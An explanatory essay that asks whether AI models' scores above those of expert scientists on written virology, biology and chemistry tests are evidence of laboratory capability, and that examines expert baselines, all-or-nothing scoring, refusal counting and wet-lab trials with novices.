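# Comparing AI models' test scores with practicing scientists' scores as evidence of laboratory capability

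## The comparison with practicing scientists and the argument built on it

In an expert comparison, evaluators report an AI model's score on a written test next to a group of scientists' score on the same questions. Non-profits, government institutes and companies that build large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) publish such comparisons for virology, molecular biology and chemistry. A well-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in April 2025. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. That was still the highest result when Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the field for the research institute Epoch AI that June, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure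 the risk*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, scored about 54% and beat every expert who had taken the test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

All of these numbers come from answers to written questions. Many readers infer from them that a model that outscores virologists could do a virologist's laboratory work or help someone else do it. That inference involves more steps than comparing the two percentages.

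### The test and its baseline

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, used to score a person or a machine. The VCT has 322 questions, many with an image, and 57 virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). The test focuses on troubleshooting questions, which describe a failed or doubtful experiment and ask what went wrong or what to do. In an invented example, much easier than the real questions, a student's cultured cells have come loose from the dish overnight, a photograph shows them floating, and the test-taker must judge which of six statements about the cause and the remedy are true.

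Many of the VCT's questions came from niche problems that the contributing virologists had encountered in their own experiments. FutureHouse, a research organization, instead built its ProtocolQA test by inserting artificial errors into public protocols, and Ho and Berg doubt that such errors resemble the ones people make in practice. OpenAI describes its TroubleshootingBench as a test of whether models can find and fix real errors in expert-written protocols.

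Test-takers get credit for a VCT question only if they select every true statement in a list and no false ones. The lists on tests of this type have 4 to 10 statements. Tossing a coin for each statement would earn credit once in 16 tries on a list of four and once in 1,024 on a list of ten. The virologists' average of 22.1% is therefore well above guessing, and reading it as a failing grade would be a mistake.

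The 22.1% is an expert baseline, the score of a group of scientists recruited to answer the same questions as the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for the VCT and related tests, experts who had not seen a question before had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

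Evaluators want such a baseline because a percentage score is hard to interpret on its own. OpenAI once reported that a model called o1-preview had scored 81% on a published biology test, without giving a human score for comparison. The blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) reported that human experts with access to Google had scored about 79% on the same test, so the model was about level with them. Another model's 43.8% on the VCT was a lower score but nearly twice the expert average on that test. Evaluators can also compare models with people who have no training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who had only the internet scored 5.1% on the VCT, against 22.2% for the experts.

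A baseline is the score a group of people achieved, which may be far below the maximum. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the VCT as saturated because its model had passed the expert score. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score on record at the time was still under 44%.

### Why not go straight to the laboratory

Readers ultimately care about bench capability, the ability to get a laboratory procedure to work physically, to a stated standard. People demonstrate it in a wet lab, where they handle cells, chemicals and other materials, and the evidence is a measured physical result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used such results in a randomized trial. To pass the cell culture task, for instance, participants had to keep a line of human cells going through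 three rounds of regrowth, with at least 85% of the cells alive in the last two. To pass the cloning task, they had to hand in two DNA constructs that matched the target sequences exactly. Staff who did not know which participants had used a language model judged the samples.

Trials like this are slow. Hong and colleagues put 153 novices through as many as 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. Average attendance was 37 sessions, so the trial took roughly 22,600 hours of participants' time, not counting staff time or materials. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model while the trial was running, and the results appeared the following February. Written tests fit into a release schedule. SecureBio had access to pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, during which it ran four written tests and two sets of computer-based tasks, and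 three of its scientists questioned the model for some 22 hours. Ho and Berg suggest that developers might run laboratory trials at intervals, perhaps every six months, given the cost of running one for every new model. Between trials, evaluators have written scores with expert baselines, and it is easy to understand why they would be tempted to treat those scores as a substitute for a trial.

### The five premises

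A reader who draws a conclusion about laboratory work from o3's score of 43.8% and virologists' score of 22.1% has to accept all of the following.

1. The scientists who sat the test can do the bench work. Otherwise the model has outscored some well-read people, and their score is no stand-in for laboratory skill. This is less automatic than it sounds. The baselines for the question sets in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* come from PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", and the example it gives of an equivalent is four or more years in biosecurity policy, a career that someone can pursue without entering a laboratory.

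2. The model beat them in a fair comparison. Fairness covers the time allowed, the tools, the effort people put in and which questions they answered. SecureBio notes that its experts often answer only a subset of a test. On one of its other tests, one expert's score rests on two questions.

3. Among people, the score reflects what makes them able to do the work. If it does, a virologist who scores 30% should on the whole get more experiments to work than one who scores 15%. If it does not, the test may be picking up something else that virologists have, such as wide reading or skill with a search engine.

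4. The score means the same for a model. A virologist who can tell why a culture died has usually learned it with dying cultures in front of her, so her right answer is also a sign of other skills that she picked up along the way. A model arrives at the same answer by a different route, and the accompanying skills may be absent.

5. The model's competence can reach the bench through somebody's hands or a machine. o3 produces text. Either a person has to put a useful question to it, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the answer when it is right, or software has to turn the text into instructions for a robot.

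Each premise looks plausible by itself, which partly explains why people pass over them so quickly, but the inference needs all five. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The premises are unlikely to be fully independent, so this figure is only an illustration. If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true. A model might be an excellent laboratory adviser even if experts' scores had nothing to do with their skill, but the evidence for that would have to come from laboratory results rather than the comparison.

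Some people do draw this inference. An AI Frontiers essay by people who took part in the testing describes a VCT score as "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability" because the questions are practical and specific. This gives some support to the third premise, since questions drawn from real laboratory problems are more likely to test what virologists use in the laboratory. It gives much less support to the fourth and fifth, because a practical question doesn't by itself establish what a model's right answer indicates or what a user can do with it. TIME went further with the headline *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, although neither the virologists nor the models had done any laboratory work for the test.

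Ho and Berg, looking at the same scores, rate the VCT as substantially more informative than the other widely used public tests. They grant that a model that outscores the experts on it lends some credibility to the worry about amateurs. Still, they "remain generally skeptical of assuming uplift from MCQs", where uplift means how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone, and MCQs are multiple-choice questions. Their main reason is that benchmarks almost always leave out real-world complications. They add that written tests generally miss the practical know-how acquired only by doing, though they suspect that skeptics overstate its importance. The dispute is therefore mostly about the fourth and fifth premises, and more question-and-answer scores of the same kind will do little to settle it.

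### Four conclusions and what would test them

"The model is as good as an expert" can mean several things, and the conclusions people draw from an expert comparison differ in how much they depend on the five premises.

The most modest reading is that the model holds the knowledge experts use. Pannu (2025) kept to this reading in testimony to the US House of Representatives in December 2025, describing the VCT as a test of virology knowledge on which some models now outperform expert virologists. This reading doesn't need the fifth premise, since a model can hold knowledge that no one acts on. It could still be tested physically. Researchers could take experiments that had really failed, collect a diagnosis of each from the model and from experts, and have the same skilled technician try out both without knowing their origin. The outcome would be the share of experiments that then work. In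 related work, the UK AI Security Institute graded model-written protocols, the instructions for laboratory procedures, for feasibility on a ten-point scale and then had some of them carried out in a wet lab to check the grades.

A stronger conclusion is that a novice can succeed in the lab with the model's advice. This matters most in discussions of misuse, because people without training would be able to do what only specialists could do before. The conclusion depends mostly on the fifth premise, which has to hold for novices. The natural test is to assign novices at random to work with or without a model and count how many produce living cells or a correct DNA construct, as Hong and colleagues did. They found no significant difference in how many completed the central sequence of tasks. On the VCT, a written test, Zhang and colleagues found that novices who could consult language models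 scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. They call the carry-over to the wet lab "an urgent open question". The difference between the two results makes sense, because a novice can succeed on a written test by submitting the model's answer, but somebody still has to act on that answer in the lab.

A third conclusion, that the model can advise an expert, depends less on the fifth premise, because scientists who already have the manual skills need less from a model. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users can spot a wrong suggestion and ask a pointed follow-up question where a novice cannot. If so, a disappointing trial with novices is weak evidence of how much a model helps a working virologist. The relevant experiment would randomize trained scientists, ideally on procedures outside their specialty, and measure how many attempts they need before the procedure works, or how many of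 them succeed at all. SecureBio judged from its own scientists' conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol that the model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, and that human input remained necessary. This is informed opinion, and a count of successful experiments could still overturn it.

The last conclusion is that the model can run the work itself, using a machine in place of human hands. In one of SecureBio's computer-based tasks, for example, the model writes a program that makes a liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA, with a simulator of the robot to work with. A high score on the VCT is weak evidence of this ability, because the virologists who set the baseline answered questions about experiments and did not program robots. The relevant physical outcome is the DNA the robot produces without a person correcting the run, and how often it matches the intended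 sequence. Even the AI Frontiers essay, which argued that the VCT scores already pointed to greater danger, denied in April 2025 that a freely available model could create and release a lethal virus on its own for a user with no expertise.

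## What the comparisons report for virology, biology and chemistry

The VCT is one of more than ten written tests on which evaluators have compared AI models with scientists. The newest scores come mostly from two documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's flagship model in September, reports results on four tests of laboratory know-how. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from four SecureBio tests that the company ran on its own model, Beam, and on 12 other open models, which anyone can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute uses private question sets, and its published results cover models released up to October 2025.

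The table lists the main comparisons with the newest scores. In the experts' column, SecureBio gives an average or a median, while OpenAI mostly gives the 80th percentile, the score that only one expert in five exceeded. A model can therefore score below OpenAI's figure and still beat the average expert. In OpenAI's rows, the number in brackets is the model's score if every question it declined to answer counts as correct.

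| Test | Questions and format | Experts' score | Newest model score | Reported by, date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 322; select every true statement | 22.1% (average), 31% (80th percentile) | GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% (63.1%) | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| VCT version 2, text-only part | 107; same format | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | Reflection AI, 2026 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 100; same format | 31% (about the median) | Beam, 61% | Reflection AI, 2026 |
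| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 200; same format | 33% (about the median) | Kimi K3, 59.3% | Reflection AI, 2026 |
| World-Class Biology | 96; short written answers | 14% (about the average) | Kimi K3, 47.9% | Reflection AI, 2026 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108; short written answers | 54% (80th percentile) | GPT-6 Astra, 41.4% (45.4%) | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60; one answer out of four | 80% (expert consensus) | GPT-6 Astra, 63.3% (90.0%) | OpenAI, September 2026 |
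| TroubleshootingBench | 156; short written answers | 36.4% (80th percentile) | GPT-6 Astra, 48.4% (63.5%) | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Biology questions | over 280; open-ended | 38% | about 61% | UK AI Security Institute, models to October 2025 |
| Biology troubleshooting | open-ended | 44% | about 83% | UK AI Security Institute, models to October 2025 |

### SecureBio's four tests

The HPCT and the MBCT have the same format and all-or-nothing scoring as the VCT. The HPCT covers practical laboratory work on pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, including influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. The MBCT covers routine methods and troubleshooting in molecular biology, biochemistry and cell biology. In World-Class Biology, test-takers write short answers to questions about research scenarios, for example what an experimental finding means. Experts wrote a marking guide for each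 question, and in Reflection AI's runs a vote among three language models decided whether an answer met it.

All 13 models scored above the experts' figure on both the HPCT (48.3% to 61%) and the MBCT (43.2% to 59.3%). All of them are open models, so beating the experts on these tests is no longer limited to the largest companies' flagship models. The order of the leading models means little, since the top five on the HPCT were within one percentage point of each other.

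A model's lead over experts can differ a lot between two tests on which the experts did about equally well. Experts scored 31% on the HPCT, which covers pathogens, and 33% on the MBCT, which covers molecular biology, a more routine subject. Beam led them by 30 points on the HPCT but by only 15.5 points, about half as much, on the MBCT. Kimi K3 was well ahead of the experts on both, scoring 60% on the HPCT and 59.3% on the MBCT.

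VCT scores from different reports are not strictly comparable because the question set keeps changing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes 350 questions, and the Astra card a month later describes 322. Reflection AI used the second version of the test, released in July 2026 with 279 questions, but only the 107 that need no image. The experts' average has barely changed (22.1% on the original set and 21.1% on those 107). But GLM-5.2's 56.4% and Astra's 55.8% come from different questions, and only Astra had to interpret images, so these scores don't show which model is better at virology.

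An average also doesn't show how many individual scientists a model beats. According to the VCT's developers, cited by Zhang and colleagues, the leading reasoning model of spring 2025 outperformed 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialties. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored all of them, by SecureBio's count.

Reflection AI warns that the scores it reports for the VCT, the MBCT and World-Class Biology do not show whether a model can carry out laboratory work or improve a user's results there.

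### OpenAI's four tests of laboratory know-how

OpenAI suspects that learning to work in a wet lab is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. It thinks the hardest parts are troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Four tests cover these skills, including the VCT under the name Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology.

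ProtocolQA Open-Ended reuses 108 of FutureHouse's multiple-choice questions but asks for a short written answer instead. Each question describes the laboratory result of a procedure with a glaring error inserted, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience answer the same questions.

OpenAI built the tacit-knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some of its 60 questions have answers that a person would normally get only by tracking down the researchers involved or knowing people in the field. Others are supposed to be answerable only by people who have tried the protocol themselves. Neither company has published the questions, so they are unlikely to have been in a model's training data. The experts' 80% is a consensus figure, not a typical scientist's score. OpenAI says it treats the most common expert response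 to each question as correct.

For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down protocols they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each of the 52 protocols. In each question, an experiment fails because of a realistic mistake, such as homogenizing a sample badly. Twelve other scientists with PhDs supplied the baseline.

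Astra scored about 25 points above OpenAI's expert figure on the VCT and about 12 above it on TroubleshootingBench, but about 13 below it on ProtocolQA. Counting refusals as correct doesn't change whether Astra beat the experts on any of these three tests, but it does on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra scored 63.3% on that test (38 of 60 questions), compared with the experts' 80%. Counting refusals and evasive answers as correct adds the equivalent of 16 questions and raises its score to 90%.

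OpenAI chose this rule to get an upper bound on what the model could do, but the bound is loose, because a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%. Astra needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right to match the experts. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the 16. But the questions it refused are presumably the ones closest to dangerous work, and it may not do as well on those. Astra is probably level with the expert consensus or a little above it, but these results can't confirm that or rule it out. OpenAI attributes most of the jump in some of Astra's reported scores to safety training, which made the model refuse more often, rather than to greater ability.

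Other evaluators treat refusals differently. On the multi-select tests, Reflection AI gives refusals no credit, so a cautious model looks weaker than it is. On World-Class Biology, it also reports accuracy with refusals excluded, which raises Beam's score from 37.9% to 39.8%. A reader who compares one company's refusal-adjusted score with another's raw score could mistake a difference in scoring method for a difference in knowledge.

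A month before Astra, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had shown the same split, passing OpenAI's bar on three of the four tests but scoring 44.14% on ProtocolQA, about ten points below the experts' 54%. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, also passed three of four. OpenAI now thinks the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturated, and is considering retiring both. That would leave the VCT, where its models score far above the experts, and ProtocolQA, where they score below them.

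### What "up to 90% better" means

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute says that today's systems are "up to 90% better than human experts" at troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments. The 90% is relative to the experts' score. The Institute wrote open-ended questions about problems that commonly come up in experiments. On the biology questions, the experts' baseline was 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, or about 83%, a lead of about 39 percentage points.

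A ratio of this kind depends heavily on how low the experts' score is. By the same arithmetic, Astra is about 150% better than virologists on the VCT, and Kimi K3 is about 240% better than biologists on World-Class Biology. The Institute's models have the smallest ratio of the three but the largest lead in percentage points, at nearly 40 compared with about 34 for the other two. A high expert score also limits how large the ratio can be. Experts scored 64% on one of the Institute's three other troubleshooting tasks that include images, so a model with a perfect score there would be only 56% better.

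Language models graded the troubleshooting answers. This let the Institute mark thousands of free-text answers, but the graders may share blind spots with the model they mark, and the Institute describes checking them as a significant focus of its work. The multi-select tests avoid this problem because a computer can compare the selected statements with the answer key. However, their format is unrealistic, since a scientist asking for help with a dying culture doesn't have a list of statements to choose from. The Institute's questions are closer to how someone would ask for help, which is a reason to take its result seriously despite the grading.

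The Institute's tests show when models overtook the experts. On its general biology questions, which cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of computational tools, the models of 2022 scored about 40% below biologists with PhDs. Models passed the biologists at the start of 2024, and the best now score about 60% above the biologists' baseline of 38%. The first model beat the experts at text-only troubleshooting in mid-2024, and every frontier model the Institute now tests does too. No model beat them on troubleshooting questions with images, such as a photograph of colonies in a dish, until mid-2025. These questions imitate what a novice following a protocol would ask, and until shortly before mid-2025 the models' answers were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory.

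### Chemistry

There is less evidence for chemistry. The Institute's chemists scored 48% on its general chemistry questions and 38% on troubleshooting, whereas its biologists scored 38% on general questions and 44% on troubleshooting. The Institute counts chemistry among the fields where models outperform experts on open-ended questions, but the 60% lead is from biology, with chemistry "quickly catching up" in 2025.

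OpenAI assigns one risk rating to biology and chemistry together. It prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. None of the four wet-lab tests is a chemistry test, so an OpenAI model's level of "biological and chemical" capability is weak evidence of how it compares with a chemist.

The best-known public test in chemistry is ChemBench, a peer-reviewed set of 2,788 questions that cover knowledge, reasoning, calculation and chemical intuition. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, reports that the leading models did well overall but had weaknesses on some basic tasks, on specialized knowledge and on judgments of preference. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, so a chemist who uses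 them for advice at the bench has to check even the confident answers. The review adds that ChemBench is no substitute for testing whether a model predicts the right products, yields or synthetic routes. A model with a strong overall score may therefore still give unreliable advice about a particular reaction.

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), which introduced a model called ether0, compared it and several leading general models with only four human evaluators. Two had PhDs in organic chemistry, one had a PhD in chemical engineering and one was a PhD candidate. They answered open-ended and multiple-choice questions, with software that drew molecules from text notation for chemical structures. A group that small can show whether a question is answerable, but one unusually good or bad member can shift its average by several points.

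### Ahead on one test, behind on another

Code World Model, a fairly small model that Meta built for writing and reasoning about computer code, scored about the same as experts on three of SecureBio's tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives its score on the text-only part of the VCT as 23.8%, against 22.0% for experts. It scored 31.2% on the HPCT, against 31.0% for experts, and 32.7% on the MBCT, against 33.0%. Meta tried several sets of standing instructions and reported the best result for each area, which may slightly inflate the model's scores. The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so the model could be somewhat above or below the experts on any of the three tests.

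Three larger open models scored higher than the experts on all of these tests, though for two of the models most of the leads were within the margin of error. The strongest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 40.7% on the VCT, 48.1% on the HPCT and 47.4% on the MBCT.

Code World Model may have matched the experts because general training on large amounts of text, including scientific papers and discussions among researchers, supplies much of what these tests reward. All-or-nothing scoring may also keep the experts' scores low enough for a modest model to reach. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and neither requires that a coding model has picked up anything like a virologist's laboratory skill. A reader who hesitates to credit Code World Model with that skill therefore has reason to hesitate about the stronger models too. The stronger models may well deserve more credit, since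 a score of 56% takes much more correct knowledge than one of 24%. But that credit has to rest on the size of the score and on other evidence, because a coding model can apparently match experts.

Meta also ran the same four models on three parts of LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's collection of practical biology tasks. These were the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, questions about DNA and protein sequences, and questions about facts that usually appear in one specific paper. All four models scored below the human experts on everything except the questions about papers, where a search tool loaded with the right papers raised their scores dramatically. gpt-oss-120b therefore scored below biologists at finding the error in a published protocol, even though it nearly doubled the virologists' score on the VCT.

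Models from several developers therefore do poorly on ProtocolQA, and the weakness appears in two formats. Having to write an answer can't be the main cause, because the models also trail scientists on the multiple-choice version, and OpenAI's models pass TroubleshootingBench, which also requires written answers. Prior exposure would make ProtocolQA the easier test, since it uses public protocols and TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished ones.

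On three of its tests, OpenAI used the experts' 80th-percentile score, which was 31% on the VCT, 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench and 54% on ProtocolQA. Astra scored 55.8%, 48.4% and 41.4% on the same tests, so its scores fell as the experts' rose. It was 24.8 points above the experts on the VCT and 12.6 points below them on ProtocolQA. Of that 37.4-point drop, 23 points come from the experts' higher score and 14.4 from Astra's lower one. Three tests are too few to establish a rule, and each test had different experts. A plausible reason for the pattern is that scientists quickly spot a glaring error in a protocol they run every month, while a model that has read about thousands of niches has an advantage on questions about niche problems.

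Someone who shares Ho and Berg's doubts about ProtocolQA's artificial errors can reasonably give less weight to the models' failure on that test. The models then look better, but this depends on which test one believes, and the comparison with experts doesn't show which one to trust.

Developers do not always publish the human scores that would show this split. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which checked company reports against a set of disclosure criteria called STREAM, added experts' scores for six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

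The tests that come closest to physical results have no expert scores. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports four tests in which a model must predict laboratory measurements, three of them using unpublished data. In one, the model is given the measured effects of about half of 411 single changes to a human protein on its activity, and predicts the rest. OpenAI set a bar of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. It missed the bar on the other three tests as well. OpenAI chose these bars through internal discussion and consultation with outside experts, and calls them preliminary. Without scores from scientists on the same predictions, there is no way to tell whether Astra's 0.40 is better or worse than a specialist would manage.

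## How the experts' score is produced and how much it moves the gap

The experts' score, which the comparisons above treat as fixed, reflects evaluators' decisions about whom to recruit, how much time to give each person, which questions to assign and which summary of the results to publish. The first two premises of the argument depend on these decisions, because the scientists in the baseline must be able to do the bench work and the model must have beaten them in a fair comparison.

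### Who sat the tests

The VCT's expert score comes from 36 virologists, according to OpenAI. ProtocolQA's comes from 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of wet-lab work, and TroubleshootingBench's comes from 12 scientists with PhDs. A year of wet-lab work doesn't show how often a person's experiments succeed. OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Reflection AI and Zhang and colleagues all describe their experts by degree, field or experience, but none mentions a check that the experts could carry out the procedures in the questions.

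Such a check is possible. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, staff examined the cells and DNA that novices produced, and a baseline group could attempt the same tasks. That would take a lot of scientists' time, and it would be quicker to ask each expert for laboratory records of, say, their last ten attempts at a procedure.

TroubleshootingBench comes closest to having one, because its questions are based on protocols that the question writers had personally used. But the 12 scientists who supplied the expert score were independent of those writers, and their own record with such protocols is unknown.

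The UK AI Security Institute uses a broader baseline group, which also includes the "equivalent professionals" described earlier, such as people with a career in biosecurity policy. The Institute doesn't give their share of the group, which could matter. Suppose one member in five worked in policy and averaged 20%, while the laboratory scientists averaged 42.5%. The whole group would then average 38%, which is the Institute's published biology baseline. A model that scored 60% above the group would be only 43% above its laboratory scientists. The share and the two subgroup averages are invented, and the real effect may be much smaller.

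The first premise is therefore reasonable but untested. It is strongest for the 36 virologists, who answered questions in their own specialties, and weakest for a group open to people who may never have done laboratory work.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does to the gap

Whether the model beats the experts in a fair comparison, and by how much, depends partly on the scoring. The VCT and SecureBio's other multi-select tests use all-or-nothing scoring, so someone who judges five of six statements correctly scores the same as someone who judges none correctly.

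Suppose a question lists six statements, and a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of judging all six correctly, and so getting the question right, is *p*⁶. At an accuracy of 78% per statement, that is 22.5%, close to the virologists' average on the VCT. At 87% it is about 43%, close to o3's score. A nine-point difference in accuracy per statement can therefore roughly double the score.

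The length of the list changes the conversion. The table gives the accuracy per statement that would produce each score if errors were independent.

| Statements in the list | Virologists (22.1%) | o3 (43.8%) | GPT-6 Astra (55.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.6% | 81.4% | 86.4% |
| 6 | 77.8% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 92.1% | 94.3% |

Depending on the length of the list, o3's lead of nearly 22 points corresponds to a difference of 6 to 13 points per statement.

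Real errors are not independent, because a virologist who misreads what went wrong in an experiment will probably misjudge several statements at once. In the extreme case, a test-taker either knows the whole answer or tosses a coin for each of the six statements. The virologists would then know the answer to about 21% of the questions and judge about 60% of statements correctly, compared with about 43% and 71% for o3. Both per-statement accuracies are much lower than under independence, but the difference between them is 11 points instead of nine, so the main result doesn't depend much on the assumption.

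A nine-point difference is still substantial. The virologists, at 78% accuracy, get 22% of the statements wrong, while o3, at 87%, gets 13% wrong, which is about 40% fewer errors. Whether all-or-nothing credit or accuracy per statement is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong suggestion does. All-or-nothing credit is fairly realistic for someone who changes four things in a protocol at once on a model's advice, because a single bad change may ruin the experiment. Accuracy per statement is more useful for a scientist who can try the suggestions one at a time, because she can get past a wrong one. In either case, a doubled score is a poor reason to call the model "twice as good as a virologist".

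Zhang and colleagues also scored their novices by edit distance, which gives credit for partial knowledge by counting the statements a test-taker would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. Novices with language models also did better than novices without them on this measure, at every point the researchers checked. An expert baseline in edit distance would show how close the virologists came on the questions they missed.

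### The virologists' old baseline of 40%

In 2025, OpenAI's system cards gave a human baseline of 40% for SecureBio's virology questions, but the company now gives 22.1%. The most likely reason for the difference is the format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* explains that for the o3 card, OpenAI used an early version of the question set and had models choose a single answer. SecureBio published its recommended all-or-nothing method after that card came out. If the 40% comes from the single-answer version, the virologists' score fell because credit became harder to earn, not because they did worse.

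The scores of OpenAI's models offer a rough check on this explanation. Its model o1 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 35% under all-or-nothing scoring, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio between the virologists' scores of 40% and 22.1% is similar, at 1.8. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the question sets also differed slightly and o3's score fell less, from 59% to 44%.

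The change of format barely altered o3's lead over the experts in percentage points, which was 19 against the 40% baseline and is about 22 against the newer one. The ratio of o3's score to the experts' changed more, from one and a half to two. The format also affected comparisons between models. When choosing a single answer, o1 and o3 tied at 59%, but under all-or-nothing scoring o3 led by nine points.

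Comparing a model's score from one format with the experts' score from the other is a serious error. Comparing o3's 59% with the virologists' 22.1% would give a lead of 37 points, of which some 15 or more come from the format. Even careful readers can easily make this mistake, because the matching human score may not have been published. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added expert scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its chart set the model's multiple-choice score on the virology questions beside an expert score from the harder version. A note under the chart discloses this, but the virology comparison still favors the model.

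### Time, help and matched questions

SecureBio's baselines gave experts 15 to 30 minutes a question and let them use any resource except language models and colleagues. These conditions partly resemble a scientist's working day, and some of the differences favor the experts while others favor the models.

The time limit probably lowers the experts' score. A virologist whose own experiment has failed can think about it overnight, look up an old notebook and run a control. Evaluators have a practical reason for the limit, because a virologist who spent half an hour on each of the VCT's 322 questions would need 161 hours, or four working weeks. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of the limit's effect. They recorded their novices' best guesses at regular intervals, and the scores of those who had only the internet hardly changed as the hours passed. Experts can presumably make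 better use of extra time, so it remains uncertain how much the limit lowers their score.

The ban on consulting colleagues may matter more. If three virologists voted on each of the six statements, each was right 78% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on about 88% of the statements. They would get the whole question right about 45% of the time, slightly more than o3. Five such virologists would reach about 63%, more than Astra. Actual panels would gain less, because virologists read the same papers and tend to get the same statements wrong. Three specialists in the same niche are also hard to find. A fair comparison might also let a model vote over several attempts, although those attempts would probably share many errors. Still, scientists with a hard problem would normally ask a colleague, and the published baseline excludes that help.

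The experts had a clear advantage in being able to search the internet, while Reflection AI gave its models no tools and had them answer each question in a single turn. But developers put a lot of work into getting high scores from their models. Reflection AI used each model's highest reasoning effort and removed a stray dollar sign that some models copied into their answers, since its software would otherwise have treated those answers as missing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a further step, in which the company trained internal versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology, to see what an attacker could turn it into. These measures make sense for finding out how dangerous a model could become, but they compare a model at its best with scientists who had half an hour and no preparation.

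Paying experts a bonus for correct answers would encourage them to try harder, but it would also give them a reason to consult a chatbot in secret, which would inflate the baseline. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most of the novices who did the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus. The researchers cite this as a reason to trust that the novices didn't cheat, but it also gave them little financial reason to do well.

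Finally, experts and models often answer different questions. On the HPCT and the MBCT, SecureBio gave each expert questions from that person's field, while the models answered the whole set. Matching raises the experts' score, since a specialist in influenza would presumably do worse on poxviruses. It can also distort the comparison in either direction. For example, if the fields with the most volunteers also have the hardest questions, the experts' average will be low for reasons unrelated to their skill. Computing the model's score on each expert's own questions and counting how many experts it beats avoids this problem. The VCT result that one model outperformed 94% of the virologists was calculated this way, and it is better evidence of a lead than the two averages are.

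### Average, 80th percentile or consensus

Evaluators also have to reduce a group's scores to one number. For the VCT, OpenAI starts from the 36 virologists' average of 22.1% and their 78th percentile score of 30.8%, which it rounds up to 31% and uses as an estimate of the 80th percentile. A model that scored 27% would beat the average virologist but fall short of OpenAI's 31% threshold. Recent flagship models all score far above this range, so on the VCT the choice of number changes the size of their lead but not whether they lead.

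On ProtocolQA, the choice of expert score does affect whether a model beats the experts. OpenAI now describes its bar of 54% as the 80th percentile of its 19 scientists. In cards from 2025, it called the same 54% the experts' consensus and also gave a median of 42%. A model that scores between 42% and 54%, such as the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol at 44.14%, is therefore above the median scientist but below the bar. Astra scored 41.4%, just under the median, or 45.4% if its refusals count as correct answers. ProtocolQA is the test on which OpenAI's models "fail" against experts, but they fall short of a strong scientist and are about level with a typical one.

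This weakens but does not remove the contrast between ProtocolQA and the VCT. Astra scores two and a half times as high as the average expert on the VCT and about the same as the median expert on ProtocolQA. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's August card gives only the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, so the lead over a typical scientist must be larger than the published 12 points by an unknown amount.

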